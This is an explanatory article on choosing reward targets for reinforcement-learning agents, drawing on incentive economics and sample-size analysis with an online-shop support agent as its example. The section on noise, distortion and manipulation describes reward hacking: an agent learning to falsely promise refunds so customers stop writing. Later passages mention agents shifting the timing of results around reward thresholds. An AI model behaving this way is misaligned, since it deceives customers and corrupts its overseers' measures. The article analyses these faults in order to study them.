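# Narrow and Broad Outcomes as Training Targets for AI Agents

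## What are narrow and broad outcomes, and why must a trainer choose between them?

Reinforcement learning is a family of methods for training a computer program by trial and reward. Developers use it to turn language models (programs that predict and write text) into agents that browse the web, write software or answer customers. The trainer has to decide which result earns the reward. A *narrow outcome* depends mostly on the agent's own actions and covers only part of what the trainer wants, such as code passing its tests or a support ticket closing. A *broad outcome* is close to what the trainer wants overall but depends only partly on the agent, such as a customer staying for years or the company making money.

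The *true objective* is what the trainer wants, whether or not anything measures it. The *measure* is the number that the trainer records and turns into reward. In chess the two are nearly the same, because a player wants to win and a win is easy to record. In most paid work they differ, so the trainer has to use a measure that is wrong in some way.

### How reward changes an agent

The basic terms follow Murphy (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning*. An agent acts in an environment and receives an observation after each action. The agent's *policy* is the rule for choosing its next action based on what it has observed so far. For a language model, the policy is the model itself, which assigns a probability to every possible next message. An *episode* is one run from a starting situation to an end point. For a chatbot, an episode is one conversation, and its length depends on what the chatbot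 writes and how the user answers.

A *reward* is a number that the agent receives after a step, and the *return* is the sum of the rewards still to come, usually with later rewards counting for less:

Gₜ = rₜ + γrₜ₊₁ + γ²rₜ₊₂ + …

The discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1. In Murphy's example, with γ at 0.99, a final reward of 1 is worth 0.86 to an agent that needs 15 steps to reach it and 0.84 to one that needs 17. At γ = 0 the agent learns only from the immediate reward. According to Nathan Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), trainers of language models usually set γ to 1 because they score the whole answer rather than each word. With γ at 1, if the only reward comes at the end, the return equals that reward.

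Policy-gradient methods do the learning. They adjust the model's parameters, θ, after each batch of episodes, in proportion to this product:

Δθ ∝ A · ∇ log π(a | s)

The first factor, A, is the *advantage*, which is the reward received minus the *baseline*, the reward expected in that situation. The second factor is the direction to move the parameters to make action *a* more likely in situation *s*. The action becomes more likely if the advantage is positive and less likely if it is negative.

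A simple baseline for each attempt is the average reward of the model's other attempts at the same task. Suppose the model makes four attempts at a ticket, and two succeed (reward 1) while two fail (reward 0). The other three attempts average 1/3 for a successful attempt and 2/3 for a failed one, so the advantages are +2/3 and −2/3. If all four had succeeded, every advantage would be zero and the model would learn nothing from that ticket. Subtracting the baseline leaves the average update unchanged, because the probabilities of all actions always sum to 1 and the effects of a constant therefore cancel out. But it removes a good deal of random variation, since a reply no longer gets credit for a ticket that any reply would have solved.

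This procedure does not identify *why* an episode went well. The simplest versions apply one advantage to all of the agent's actions, including useless and harmful ones. That is tolerable for a short answer, but *From Reasoning to Agentic* (Zhang, 2026), a survey of the field, reports that agents often work through 10 to 100 or more turns before receiving a single reward. One wrong tool call at turn 3 then gets the same penalty as dozens of correct actions after it. *Credit assignment* means finding out which actions, or which agents, caused a result.

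### A support agent and its possible targets

Take an agent that answers support tickets for an online shop. The shop sells kitchen goods, and its customers pay for a yearly membership that gives them free delivery. An episode starts when a customer writes in and ends when the conversation closes. The owner wants a business that does well for many years and treats its customers decently. No dashboard displays that, so the owner might reward the agent for any of these instead:

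- the ticket is marked resolved;
- the customer does not write again within a week;
- the customer renews the membership;
- the company makes a profit.

The list runs from narrow to broad, and companies already train agents near its narrow end. In March 2026 VentureBeat reported that the software company Intercom, since renamed Fin after its support agent, had built reinforcement learning systems on real resolution outcomes. The agent was handling more than two million conversations a week and resolved 67% of its customers' issues on average, up from 23% at launch, though much besides reinforcement learning changed over those years.

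Fin publishes its definition of a resolution because it charges $0.99 for each one. A resolution is "confirmed" if the customer replies with something like "OK thanks". It is "assumed" if the customer leaves after an answer and stays silent for 24 hours. A conversation therefore counts as resolved even if the customer gives up in frustration and leaves without asking for more help, although the company cancels the charge if that customer returns to the same conversation. If the agent's last message was a clarifying question and the customer never replies, Fin does not count a resolution.

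VentureBeat does not say whether the training reward follows this billing rule, but it describes an effort to teach the model the difference between a solved problem and a customer who is still frustrated. An agent whose reward copied the billing rule would sometimes earn more by guessing at an answer than by asking what the customer meant. The company recognizes that silence is weak evidence. Its researcher Vinicius Ribeiro, in Intercom's *Was that helpful?* (2025), rates confirmed resolutions above assumed ones because the user has given a clear signal. He warns that mistaking a bad experience for a good one leaves the user without help and the client with an unfair charge. Fin advertises 8.6% more *confirmed* resolutions for a later model, Apex 2.0.

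How broad an outcome is also depends on whose objective it is measured against. Fin charges for each resolution, so the number of resolutions is fairly close to a measure of its revenue. But a shop that buys the service wants to keep its customers, and the same number is a narrow proxy for that.

### Four properties that can come apart

"Narrow" and "broad" each bundle two properties, how much of the true objective a measure covers and how much of its variation the agent causes. People often fold in two more: how long the measure takes to arrive, and whether it judges results or steps. Along the shop's list the first three move together, which is why they are easy to confuse. The last three rows of this table break the pattern. (The entries are rough judgements for an imaginary shop.)

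| Measure | Share of the true objective it covers | Share of its variation the agent causes | When it arrives | What it judges |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ticket marked resolved | Small | Large | Within a day | Result |
| No new message within a week | Somewhat larger | Moderate | A week later | Result |
| Customer renews | Large | Small | Up to a year later | Result |
| Company profit | Largest | Very small | Each quarter or year | Result |
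| Profit in a simulated one-agent shop | Largest | Nearly all | Minutes, but thousands of steps | Result |
| One customer's purchase | Small | Very small | Minutes or days | Result |
| A supervisor's score for each draft reply | Depends on what the supervisor looks for | Large | Before the reply goes out | Step |

In the simulated shop, one agent sets the prices, orders the stock and answers the customers. Profit covers nearly everything the shop's owner could want. It is also attributable to the agent, because the trainer can run the same year again with the same random draws, so any difference in profit between two runs comes from what the agent did. The same method works for single decisions. Zhang shows that if a trainer restores the exact situation before an action, then plays out that action and an alternative under the same conditions, the average difference in return is an unbiased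 estimate of what the action contributed. In a real shop, profit is hard to trace back to one agent, more because the trainer can't replay the same conditions than because profit is a broad outcome.

A single purchase is the opposite case. *Optimizing Conversational Product Recommendation via Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes a sales agent that learns to steer a conversation towards a final objective, such as the customer adopting a product. Suppose the shop's agent recommends a kettle this way. The sale is a small part of what the owner wants, since it leaves out whether the customer needed a kettle or will send it back. Yet whether the sale happens depends mostly on the customer's budget, the state of the old kettle and the price at a rival shop.

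Some invented figures illustrate the size of the gap. Suppose a good reply closes a ticket 90% of the time and a poor one 30% of the time, and the agent writes each kind half the time. Reply quality then accounts for 37.5% of the variance in "ticket marked resolved". Now suppose a good recommendation raises the chance of a purchase from 10% to 11%. By the same calculation, recommendation quality accounts for about 0.03% of the variance in purchases. Both measures are small, specific and quick, but the agent can learn almost nothing from whether any one conversation leads to a purchase.

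The *horizon* is the delay between an action and the last result for which the agent is rewarded, and trainers can measure it in steps or in time. A simulated year may take ten minutes to run but contain thousands of decisions, which makes credit assignment hard. If the agent is instead rewarded when no new message arrives within a week, the conversation may contain only three replies, but the trainer must then wait seven days for the result. That delay mostly just slows training.

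Whether a measure judges results or steps depends on what was labeled, not on how many scores it produces. Lambert's textbook describes an outcome reward model that gives a score at every token (a word or piece of a word) of an answer. Each score estimates the chance that the answer will turn out to be correct, and the model learned from labels on final answers alone. A process reward model learns from labels that mark each step of reasoning as correct, neutral or incorrect. A trainer who judges steps must still choose between a narrow and a broad outcome. For example, a supervisor who reads each draft reply could ask whether it will close the ticket or whether it is good for the shop.

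### Noise, distortion and manipulation

Employers faced these difficulties long before anyone trained a language model. In *Performance Measure Properties and Incentives*, a study of how car dealerships pay their managers, Gibbs, Merchant and colleagues (2007) distinguish several faults a performance measure can have. Three of them apply directly to the shop.

*Noise* is variation in a measure that the agent's actions did not cause. For example, when a courier strike delays every parcel, customers write again within the week however well the agent answered them the first time. The agent's reward then falls for a reason unrelated to its replies.

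*Distortion* is a mismatch between how a measure weighs the agent's activities and how the true objective weighs them. Suppose several customers complain about the same faulty kettle. The most valuable thing the agent could do is warn the warehouse, but the measure "ticket marked resolved" gives that no weight, so training never reinforces that behavior. The agent answers each complaint politely and honestly, while the warehouse keeps shipping the faulty kettles.

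*Manipulation* means raising a measure in a way that does not serve the true objective, or that harms it. For example, the owner rewards the agent when a customer does not write again within a week. In training, the agent happens to tell some customers that a refund takes ten working days, when nobody has ordered one. Those customers wait for the refund and do not write within the week, so the advantage is positive and the false promise becomes more common. When an AI system learns or carries out manipulation to obtain reward, researchers call it *reward hacking*.

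People often use "gaming" for both distortion and manipulation, but Gibbs and colleagues distinguish them because they arise at different times. Distortion is present in the weights before any work begins. Manipulation depends on what the worker learns on the job, such as that a customer who has been promised a date does not write back, and it can appear even when the measure's weights looked right at the start. An owner who gave the warehouse warning its proper weight would still have to deal with the false refunds.

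A trainer has to choose because reducing one of the three faults can worsen another. Judging a department head by the department's profit instead of the whole firm's removes a good deal of noise. But as Gibbs and colleagues point out, the narrower measure also leaves out some of the person's real work, such as help given to other departments. The shop's owner faces the same problem. Rewarding the agent for tickets marked resolved excludes the effects of courier strikes and the rival's sale, but it also excludes the effects of the faulty kettles. Profit includes all of these effects, but it also gives the agent a possible reason to influence anything else that affects profit, including people whom the owner never meant it to influence. Combining several measures doesn't remove the choice, since somebody still has to set the weights.

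The owner therefore has three questions to settle. The first is which target gives a signal that the agent can learn from with the tickets and time the shop has. The second is which target is hardest to manipulate as the agent grows more capable. Some researchers, including David Silver and Richard Sutton, want to reward agents with real-world quantities, while others expect such rewards to widen what an agent tries to control. The third is how a trainer should choose when the most learnable target is not the safest one. Economists have a formula for this problem in the case of human employees.

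## What does the economics of incentives say about noisy and distorted measures?

Economists treat the shop owner's difficulty as a *principal-agent problem*. A principal (the owner) hires someone to do a job but cannot observe their effort. She sees only the result, which depends partly on effort and partly on luck, and has to decide how much of the pay should depend on it. Suppose for now that the support worker is a human rather than an AI agent. In the basic theory, the only reason not to tie pay entirely to results is that people dislike risk. A worker whose income drops with every courier strike will want a higher average wage to compensate, and the owner has to pay it.

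### Which signals belong in the contract

Accountants have a rule for this, the *controllability principle*: a manager's pay should depend only on things the manager can control. The rule sounds fair, and it favors narrow outcomes. Holmström (1979), in *Moral hazard and observability*, proved a different one, which economists call the *informativeness principle*. An extra signal is worth adding to a contract if and only if it carries information about what the worker did beyond what the existing signals already carry. In symbols, if x is the result the owner already sees, y the extra signal and e the worker's effort, then y is worthless exactly when

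p(x, y | e) = p(x | e) · p(y | x)

so that, once x is known, effort makes no difference to y.

Noise alone is never a reason to ignore a signal. The owner can give even a very noisy signal a weight so small that the added risk is negligible compared with the gain in incentive.

Holmström's example is a repairman whose care determines how long a machine runs before it breaks. The machine also contains a component that he cannot affect. If the owner can find out which part failed, the better contract uses that information and pays the repairman more when the fault lay outside his control. Information about a component he cannot affect is therefore useful, because it helps the owner judge how much the breakdown reflects his work.

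In his Nobel lecture, Holmström (2016), in *Pay For Performance and Beyond*, took up the conflict with the accountants directly. When an employer compares workers with one another, each worker's pay depends on what colleagues do, which seems to break the controllability principle. But the comparison filters out conditions they all share. If every support worker in the shop gets more repeat messages during a courier strike, the increase is no evidence against any one of them. Holmström's repaired version of the principle is to pay on the most informative measure available. (The baseline in reinforcement learning does much the same job.)

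Insurance illustrates the opposite case. A burglary is some evidence that the householder was careless, so a good policy makes the householder pay a fixed amount toward the loss. But if precautions affect only whether a burglar gets in, not how much he takes, the size of the loss adds no information about the precautions, so the insurer should cover the rest.

The principle assumes that the signal costs nothing to collect, and it doesn't show how much a signal is worth. A more important limit is that it comes from a model in which the worker decides only how hard to work. When the job has several parts, filtering out luck can do harm. Holmström gives the example of an oil company. Removing the effect of oil prices from executives' pay would make their pay depend less on luck, but it would also give them less reason to consider oil prices when they invest.

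### Several duties and one measure

Incentive theory implied that bonuses should be everywhere, yet most employees earned a fixed wage, even in jobs with good, objective measures of output. In *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, Holmström and Milgrom (1991) argued that this was because a bonus also determines how workers divide their attention. Opponents of paying teachers by test scores had made the same argument informally, saying that teachers would drill the basic skills on the test and drop curiosity, creative thinking and writing.

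In the model, a worker is content to work up to a certain number of hours without a bonus and does not mind how those hours are divided among duties. On a fixed wage, the support worker therefore divides the day as the owner asks, say six hours on tickets and two on tracing faulty stock. If the owner adds even a small bonus for each ticket, an hour on tickets pays more than an hour on stock and is no more tiring, so the worker spends all eight hours on tickets. If tracing faulty stock is essential to the business, the owner does better to offer no ticket bonus. Holmström and Milgrom proved this for a building contractor, some of whose work (courtesy, attention to detail) nobody can measure. The proof holds even if the contractor does not mind risk.

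An employer can therefore encourage an unmeasured duty by paying less for the duties that compete with it. It also follows that a worker's control over a measure is a poor reason to use it. Holmström says in the lecture that employees tend to like measures they can control, such as costs, but these often leave out much of the value the employee creates, and should then carry only weak incentives.

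When Holmström and Milgrom wrote, fast-food firms such as McDonald's and Burger King owned about 30% of their restaurants and franchised the rest. A franchisee kept at least 90% of each extra dollar of sales, while the manager of a company-owned restaurant, doing nearly the same job, typically got no bonus based on sales or profit. The franchisee also owns the restaurant's long-term value, and the incentive to protect that value can balance a strong incentive to sell today. A salaried manager with the same sales incentive would have nothing to balance it.

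The economist George Baker examined what happens when a measure registers the worker's activities but weighs them wrongly. According to Holmström and Milgrom's summary of his 1992 paper, an employer who knows that the weights are wrong weakens the incentive. In 2002 Baker expressed the mismatch as a single angle. According to Kaarbøe and Olsen's *Distorted Performance Measures and Dynamic Incentives* (2006), he used this angle to explain why firms put little weight on some very precise measures and why informative measures can degrade. For example, a school system can learn a good deal from test scores as long as teachers' pay does not depend on them.

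### The linear model

A short calculation puts noise and distortion into one formula. The worker chooses an amount of effort for each duty, e = (e₁, e₂), where the first is answering tickets and the second is warning the warehouse about faulty stock. Then

true value = f·e = f₁e₁ + f₂e₂

measure = g·e + noise = g₁e₁ + g₂e₂ + noise

Each number in f is the value to the owner of a unit of effort on one duty, and the corresponding number in g is how much that unit moves the measure. The noise has mean zero and variance s². The owner pays a salary plus b times the measure, so b is the bonus rate.

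Effort costs the worker ½|e|² = ½(e₁² + e₂²), so each extra unit is more tiring than the last. Risk costs the worker ½rb²s², where r is now risk aversion, not reward. The bonus rate b is squared because doubling it doubles the swings in pay, which quadruples the variance.

The worker chooses e to maximize expected bonus minus effort cost, b(g·e) − ½|e|², which gives e = bg. The worker therefore divides effort among the duties in proportion to g, whatever the owner's priorities, and the bonus rate b changes only the total.

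The surplus that the two of them share is the value produced minus the costs of effort and risk. The salary drops out, since it only moves money from one to the other. Putting e = bg into f·e − ½|e|² − ½rb²s² gives

surplus = b(f·g) − ½b²(|g|² + rs²)

and setting the derivative with respect to b to zero gives the best bonus rate and the surplus it yields:

b* = f·g / (|g|² + rs²)

surplus* = (f·g)² / (2(|g|² + rs²))

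Budde (2006), in *Performance measure congruity in linear agency models with interactive tasks*, splits this surplus into three factors:

surplus* = ½|f|² × cos²θ × |g|² / (|g|² + rs²)

The first factor is the best possible surplus, the second is the share left after distortion, and the third is the share left after noise. The second factor depends on Baker's angle θ between f and g, where cos θ = f·g / (|f||g|). The angle is zero when the measure weights the duties in the same proportions as the owner does, and at 90 degrees the measure is useless.

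Suppose a unit of effort on either duty is worth the same to the owner, so f = (1, 1) and the best possible surplus is 1. Suppose also that "tickets marked resolved" measures only the first duty, so g = (1, 0), and has no noise. The angle between f and g is 45 degrees, the best bonus rate is 1, and the surplus is 0.5. Profit measures both duties correctly, so g = (1, 1), but it is noisy, so its surplus is 2/(2 + rs²). The table also gives the surplus when the owner uses both measures at their best bonus rates, which is ½ + 1/(2(1 + rs²)).

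| Cost of noise, rs² | Tickets only | Profit only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.67 | 0.75 |
| 2 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.67 |
| 6 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.57 |

The narrow and the broad measure tie at rs² = 2. Under the ticket bonus, the worker produces a value of 1 at an effort cost of 0.5. Under the profit bonus, at its best rate of ½, the worker splits effort evenly and produces the same value at an effort cost of 0.25, but the risk costs another 0.25. The last column illustrates the informativeness principle. However noisy profit becomes, adding a small profit bonus to the ticket bonus beats the ticket bonus alone, because only profit reflects the warnings to the warehouse.

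The same formula covers manipulation if one of the worker's activities raises the measure but produces no value. In an example from Holmström's lecture, f = (1, 0) and g = (1, 1). At a bonus rate of 1, the worker puts as much effort into manipulation as into real work, and the total cost of effort equals the value produced, leaving no surplus. Halving the rate raises the surplus to 0.25, out of a possible 0.5. No bonus rate does better, because every rate leads the worker to put equal effort into both activities.

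Holmström's real-world example is Wells Fargo, a bank that strongly rewarded branch managers for selling more products to existing customers and measured their performance daily. As the targets tightened, some managers opened accounts without the customers' knowledge. By the estimate he cites, those accounts earned the bank about $2.6 million. The bank paid $185 million in penalties, and thousands of employees lost their jobs or resigned.

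Baker's angle depends on the assumption that the duties are equally hard for the worker and that doing one doesn't make another easier or harder. Budde gives an example in which one duty does make the other easier, as when a worker who logs faulty kettles can answer the next complaint about one faster. The owner values only the first duty and the measure weighs both equally, so the angle implies that the measure can achieve half of the best possible surplus. The true figure is three quarters, because even the ideal worker would do some of the second duty. The lost surplus depends on how far the behavior that a measure produces differs from the best behavior, which can't be determined from the weights alone.

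### What car dealers do

The formula implies that employers should give less weight to noisier measures, but for a long time the evidence on this was poor. *The Tenuous Trade-Off between Risk and Incentives* (Prendergast, 2002) challenged the prediction. In practice, pay based on output can be more common where the environment is more uncertain.

The car dealership study by Gibbs and colleagues offers a way to reconcile the two by separating two kinds of risk. *Uncontrollable risk* comes from events the employee can neither influence nor respond to, and is the noise in the formula. *Controllable risk* comes from events that nobody could foresee when the contract was signed but that the employee observes in time to act on. For example, a sales manager doesn't cause a rival dealership's price cut, but a good one will respond to it, and the owner wants to reward that response. More uncontrollable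 risk is therefore a reason for weaker incentives, while more controllable risk is a reason for stronger ones, so a study that combines them could find a positive, a negative or no relationship between risk and incentives.

Gibbs and colleagues mailed surveys to 1,203 American dealerships and received 1,057 responses from 326 of them. Managers described their pay and rated each measure behind their bonuses from 1 to 5 on five properties, such as how much it reflected factors outside their control and how much it encouraged manipulation. Bonuses were larger on measures that outside factors affected less, that encouraged cooperation with other departments, and that were harder to manipulate. They were also larger where managers reported more competition, as one would expect if competition brings controllable risk. Formula bonuses were smaller where a dealership put more emphasis on customer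 service, much of which is hard to count, in line with the multitask theory. Contrary to one prediction, owners did not put less weight on measures that focused managers on the short term.

The dealers based 74% of main bonuses on the results of the manager's own unit, usually a department, 18% on a broader measure and 8% on a narrower one. Owners often used a second bonus to correct the first. Its measure was more likely than the main one to cover only part of the department, or a different department. The second bonus was larger when its measure was better than the main one at encouraging cooperation or was harder to manipulate.

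No dealership in the sample put customer satisfaction into a bonus formula. Owners rewarded it through discretionary bonuses, which about one manager in four or five received in a given year. Managers also reported that missing a target was more likely to hurt their autonomy, raises, promotion prospects or continued employment if the measure was easy to manipulate. Gibbs and colleagues interpret this as deterrence, because a supervisor who later learns more can punish a manager for manipulating the number. That may be right, but managers were asked only about missing a target, and punishing them for low scores on an easily manipulated measure would also give them more reason to manipulate it.

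These are managers' perceptions from one industry, and about a quarter of the dealerships responded. They are decent evidence of how owners design bonuses, but we would need data on what happened to the business to judge whether the owners were right.

Pascal Courty and Gerald Marschke studied how job-training agencies gamed short-term performance measures, and Gibbs and colleagues draw on their work to explain manipulation. Holmström's lecture describes a common form of gaming among salespeople who get a lump sum for reaching a monthly target. Once they have reached the target, or have no hope of reaching it, they push their remaining sales into the next month. A flat commission removes the reason to do this, because each sale is worth the same whenever it comes. An AI agent that can influence the timing of its results would have the same reason to shift them if its reward jumps at a threshold.

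### What carries over to a trained model

Risk aversion does not carry over to AI training, at least for standard methods. Policy-gradient training raises the average reward and does not penalize its variability. So r = 0, the noise variance s² drops out of the formula, and the surplus is ½|f|²cos²θ. In the worked example, the surplus is then 1 for profit and 0.5 for tickets, however noisy profit is. Without risk aversion, an undistorted measure always beats a distorted one in this model.

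If that is right, the usual economic argument for narrow measures, that they spare the worker risk, gives a trainer no reason to use them. The case for narrow targets has to rest on something the model leaves out, most obviously limited data. This is an inference from the formula, since Baker and Holmström were not writing about machine learning. The worker in the model knows g from the first day and responds to it perfectly. A learning agent has to discover from its rewards which actions raise the measure, and noise makes each reward less informative. An employer would have to pay extra wages because of a courier strike, whereas a trainer has to run extra episodes. The choice between narrow and broad targets therefore depends on how many episodes a broad outcome needs. Extra episodes average out noise but do not reduce distortion, because an agent with unlimited data learns to follow g exactly.

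The example also makes profit look better than it is by assuming that profit weights everything just as the owner does. Real profit misses things too. For example, it includes this quarter's revenue from a customer who has been misled but has not yet noticed. A trainer choosing between two actual measures is therefore choosing between two that are both at some angle to the trainer's goal.

The multitask result carries over better to AI agents because it doesn't depend on risk. Holmström and Milgrom also point out that waste from manipulation can replace risk as the limit on the bonus, with the same optimal incentives. In 2026, researchers applied the multitask model directly to AI agents.

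It is less clear what a "weak incentive" would mean for a model. A worker weighs the bonus against a dislike of effort, which a model doesn't have. Doubling every reward mostly doubles the size of the learning steps. The nearest equivalent to the worker's dislike of effort is probably the penalty that many trainers impose when a model drifts from its original behavior. With that penalty, the size of the reward matters, and a reward that is small relative to the penalty acts like a low bonus rate and keeps the model from moving very far in the direction of g. On this analogy, the economists' advice to weaken incentives on a distorted measure becomes advice to train less hard on it.

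Keeping the reward weights secret is another remedy that seems not to survive the move. Ederer, Holden and Meyer (2018), in *Gaming and strategic opacity in incentive provision*, analyzed employers who decide at random which of two duties will earn more and don't reveal the choice in advance. A cautious worker then does some of each, as a student who hasn't seen the exam questions studies the whole syllabus. But this works only if the worker is risk-averse enough. If not, some openly announced contract does better. A learner that maximizes average reward responds to the average of the random weights, so the trainer could announce that average and get the same behavior with less noise. (Holding back a measure entirely, so that training never touches it and it stays useful as a check, is a different idea, and this argument is no objection to it.)

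Employers also rely on things outside the contract. The dealers had promotion and dismissal, and Holmström acknowledges that a worker may dislike manipulation on moral grounds. A model in training has no career to protect. Whether it has anything like scruples depends on its earlier training, and further training on a distorted measure may weaken them.

A trainer has an advantage over an employer because it can keep a complete record of the agent's messages and tool calls. In Holmström's model, a principal who could see what the worker does would specify the right action and penalize anything else. But the trainer still has to judge whether each action was right, and in the cases where Gibbs and colleagues expect strong incentives to work well, the worker knows things about the situation that the employer doesn't. If the support agent comes to understand the customers better than the owner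 does, the owner may be unable to tell a good reply from a poor one by reading it, and would have to wait for the result.

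## How much training data does a broad outcome cost?

To see how many extra episodes a noisy outcome needs, it helps to follow the noise from the reward into the model's parameters.

### From a noisy reward to a noisy update

Suppose the support agent has two ways of answering a common question and uses each half the time. The clearer reply resolves 75% of tickets and the other resolves 70%. The reward for one ticket then has two parts:

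r = q(a) + u

Here q(a) is the average reward for reply *a*, and u is luck, meaning everything else that decided whether this ticket closed. Luck averages zero whichever reply the agent sends. With a baseline b, the update from one episode is proportional to

(r − b) ∇ log π(a) = (q(a) − b) ∇ log π(a) + u ∇ log π(a)

The last term averages to zero over many episodes, so luck does not bias the training. But in any one episode, the term moves the parameters as far as a real difference of the same size would. For example, if an easygoing customer happens to get the worse reply, the update makes that reply more likely.

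The simplest possible model has one parameter, which sets the odds of sending the clearer reply. Its expected update is 0.0125 in the right direction, but the standard deviation of a single update is about 0.22, roughly 18 times as large. Even when averaged over a batch of 100 tickets, the update favors the worse reply 29% of the time.

Those figures include a baseline of 0.725, the average resolution rate. Without it, the variance of the update would be 3.6 times as large, because every resolved ticket would reinforce whichever reply the agent had sent. *Maximum Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* (2026) measures the quality of a gradient by dividing its variance by its squared average. The example scores about 1,160 on this measure without a baseline and 320 with one (lower is better). In the paper's experiments, a baseline consistently lowered the variance, and it mattered most when the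 model made few attempts at each task.

A baseline can remove whatever the trainer could have predicted without knowing which action the agent took. Formally, the baseline must be independent of the answer once the prompt is fixed (*Baselines and Score Centering in Policy Gradient Estimation*, 2026). It can therefore account for more than the ticket's difficulty. In *Variance Reduction for Reinforcement Learning in Input-Driven Environments*, Mao, Bojja Venkatakrishnan and colleagues (2018) studied queues, computer networks and other systems disturbed by random outside inputs. They derived a baseline that takes the outside input into account, and it made training more stable without adding bias. The shop could do the same with courier strikes by comparing each ticket only with others from the same strike.

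This works only for causes that somebody records and that the agent does not influence. If the baseline included the customer's mood *after* the reply, it would subtract part of the credit a good reply deserves. No baseline can correct for a cancellation if nobody learns the reason for it.

### The sample-size rule

Statisticians have a standard rule for how many observations it takes to tell two behaviors apart. For an 80% chance of detecting a real difference, and a 5% chance of a false alarm when there is none, the number of episodes of *each* behavior is

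n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × (noise / effect)² ≈ 15.7 × (noise / effect)²

The noise is the standard deviation of the measure across episodes, and the effect is the difference between the two behaviors' averages. For a yes-or-no result that happens with probability p, the noise is √(p(1 − p)). The rule also fits policy gradients. In the two-reply example, a batch of this size makes the average update about 2.8 times its standard error.

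The table applies the rule to the shop, with invented effects.

| Reward | Noise | Effect | Episodes of each behavior |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ticket resolved (70% to 75%) | 0.46 | 0.05 | 1,300 |
| Kettle purchased (10% to 11%) | 0.30 | 0.01 | 14,000 |
| Customer renews (80% to 80.2%) | 0.40 | 0.002 | 627,000 |

The noise is about the same for resolutions (first row) and renewals (last row). Renewals need about 480 times as many episodes because one reply changes them so little, and halving the effect quadruples the number of episodes needed. A company with 1,000 tickets a week could compare two replies by resolutions in under three weeks. Comparing them by renewals would take 24 years, plus up to a year's wait for the last results. Fin's agent handles enough conversations in a week for the renewal comparison, but they are spread over many client companies, and ten tickets from one customer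 still give only one renewal result.

The rule is stricter than training requires. Training can make progress through many small updates even if a good share of them go the wrong way, so each update doesn't need to pass a significance test. If the trainer accepts a one-in-four chance that a comparison favors the worse reply, about 36,000 renewals of each kind are enough. One batch of episodes can also teach the model about many behaviors, which further reduces the data needed. Both reductions apply equally to resolutions, so the ratio is still 480.

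The ratio depends heavily on the assumed effect. If the better reply raised renewals by 0.4 points instead of 0.2, the data requirement would fall by three quarters, to about 157,000. The trainer rarely knows the effect beforehand and would need the same data to estimate it.

### Sharing a result with others

A broad outcome usually has many contributors. Suppose k agents each handle one ticket, and each receives the team's total as its reward. If the tickets are independent and equally noisy, the total has k times the variance of one ticket, but a better reply by one agent still raises it by only 0.05. The squared ratio of noise to effect is therefore k times as large, and so is the number of episodes needed to detect the improvement. Using the average instead of the total doesn't reduce that number, because dividing by k shrinks the effect and the noise equally.

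With 20 agents, each comparison takes about 26,000 rounds of each behavior instead of 1,300. All 20 agents can learn from the same rounds, but every round uses 20 tickets, so the team needs 20 times as many tickets as it would if each agent received only the results of its own tickets.

Contributors are seldom fully independent. If the results of any two tickets have a correlation of 0.1, because the same strike or faulty kettle affects both, 20 agents need 58 times as much training data as one agent, rather than 20 times. Difference rewards are meant to remove the noise that other agents add to an agent's reward, by subtracting what the result would have been without that agent.

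### Comparing attempts from the same start

The most common way of computing a baseline for language-model agents is *group relative policy optimization* (GRPO), which researchers at the Chinese company DeepSeek introduced in 2024. The model makes a group of attempts at one task, and each attempt gets the advantage

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − group mean) / (group standard deviation)

This is close to the baseline in the earlier four-attempt example, which averaged only the *other* attempts. *Baselines and Score Centering in Policy Gradient Estimation* shows that, before the division by the standard deviation, the two methods' gradients differ only by a constant factor, which is 3/4 for a group of four.

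Subtracting the group mean removes anything that adds the same amount to every attempt in the group, such as the ticket's difficulty. In a simulator, it can also remove luck that every attempt shares. Suppose swings in demand move a simulated shop's yearly profit by £50,000, and all other luck moves it by £5,000. If every attempt in a group faces the same demand, only the £5,000 variation remains, and the trainer needs about a hundredth as many episodes.

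Attempts at the same task can still have different luck, so the trainer has to deliberately give them the same conditions. *Luck Is Not Skill* (2026) describes a simulated world of customers and orders in which some tool requests fail for the rest of an episode. In one version, all attempts in a group share a schedule of outages, while in the other each attempt draws its own and may score above its group's mean just because its tools worked.

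The trainer cannot replay a real market, or test two replies to the same message on a real customer without one affecting the response to the other. The trainer can randomly send different replies to different customers during the same week, which cancels out the strike's effect but leaves the differences between customers. Language models can play the customers and be replayed at will, but the agent will then learn what keeps simulated customers, which may differ from what keeps real ones.

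Training on live customers allows no replays, so the baseline can't be the mean of a group of attempts at the same ticket. *Single-stream Policy Optimization* (2025) computes the baseline separately from the current attempts, because the mean of 8 or 16 attempts is a noisy estimate. For a ticket with a 70% chance of success, the mean of eight attempts has a standard error of 16 percentage points. The paper proposes this method for repeatable prompts, but the method doesn't need repeats.

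### A theoretical bound for rewards at the end

So far each episode has contained one decision. Chen, Jia and colleagues (2025), in *Outcome-Based Online Reinforcement Learning*, analyzed episodes of many steps with a single reward at the end. They constructed a learning algorithm and proved that the number of episodes it needs is at most on the order of

C · d · H³ / ε²

leaving out logarithmic factors. The symbols mean the following:

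- H is the number of steps in an episode.
- ε is how far the learned policy may fall short of the best one, on a scale where the total reward lies between 0 and 1.
- d measures how complicated the functions are that the learner uses to predict rewards, roughly their number of adjustable parameters.
- C is the *coverability*, which measures how much the situations that different policies reach differ from one another. It is small if one fixed mixture of situations and actions represents reasonably well whatever any policy might run into.

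Doubling the length of the task multiplies the bound by eight. The bound also grows in proportion to 1/ε², as in the sample-size rule. To be sure of capturing a gain of 0.2 points in renewals, ε has to be below 0.002, which makes 1/ε² at least 250,000. For a gain of 5 points in resolutions, a 1/ε² of 400 is enough.

Chen and colleagues found that this bound is only about H times larger than the one for a comparable algorithm that receives a reward at every step. Under bounded coverability, then, learning from only the final result need not require vastly more data. But the guarantee is for an algorithm that nobody uses on language models, and it assumes that the learner's functions can represent the true rewards and values. With billions of parameters in place of d, the bound is far too loose for planning a training run, so it is more useful as a guide to which quantities matter.

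Chen and colleagues also proved that learning from only a final reward can take exponentially more episodes. Their proof uses a family of two-step tasks in which the learner knows how each action changes the situation but not the rewards. With a reward after each step, an existing method comes within ε of the best policy in about d²/ε² episodes. With only the sum of the two rewards, any algorithm that reliably comes within 0.1 of the best policy needs a number of episodes that grows exponentially with d. Doubling d therefore quadruples the number of episodes needed with per-step rewards, and roughly squares the number needed with only their sum.

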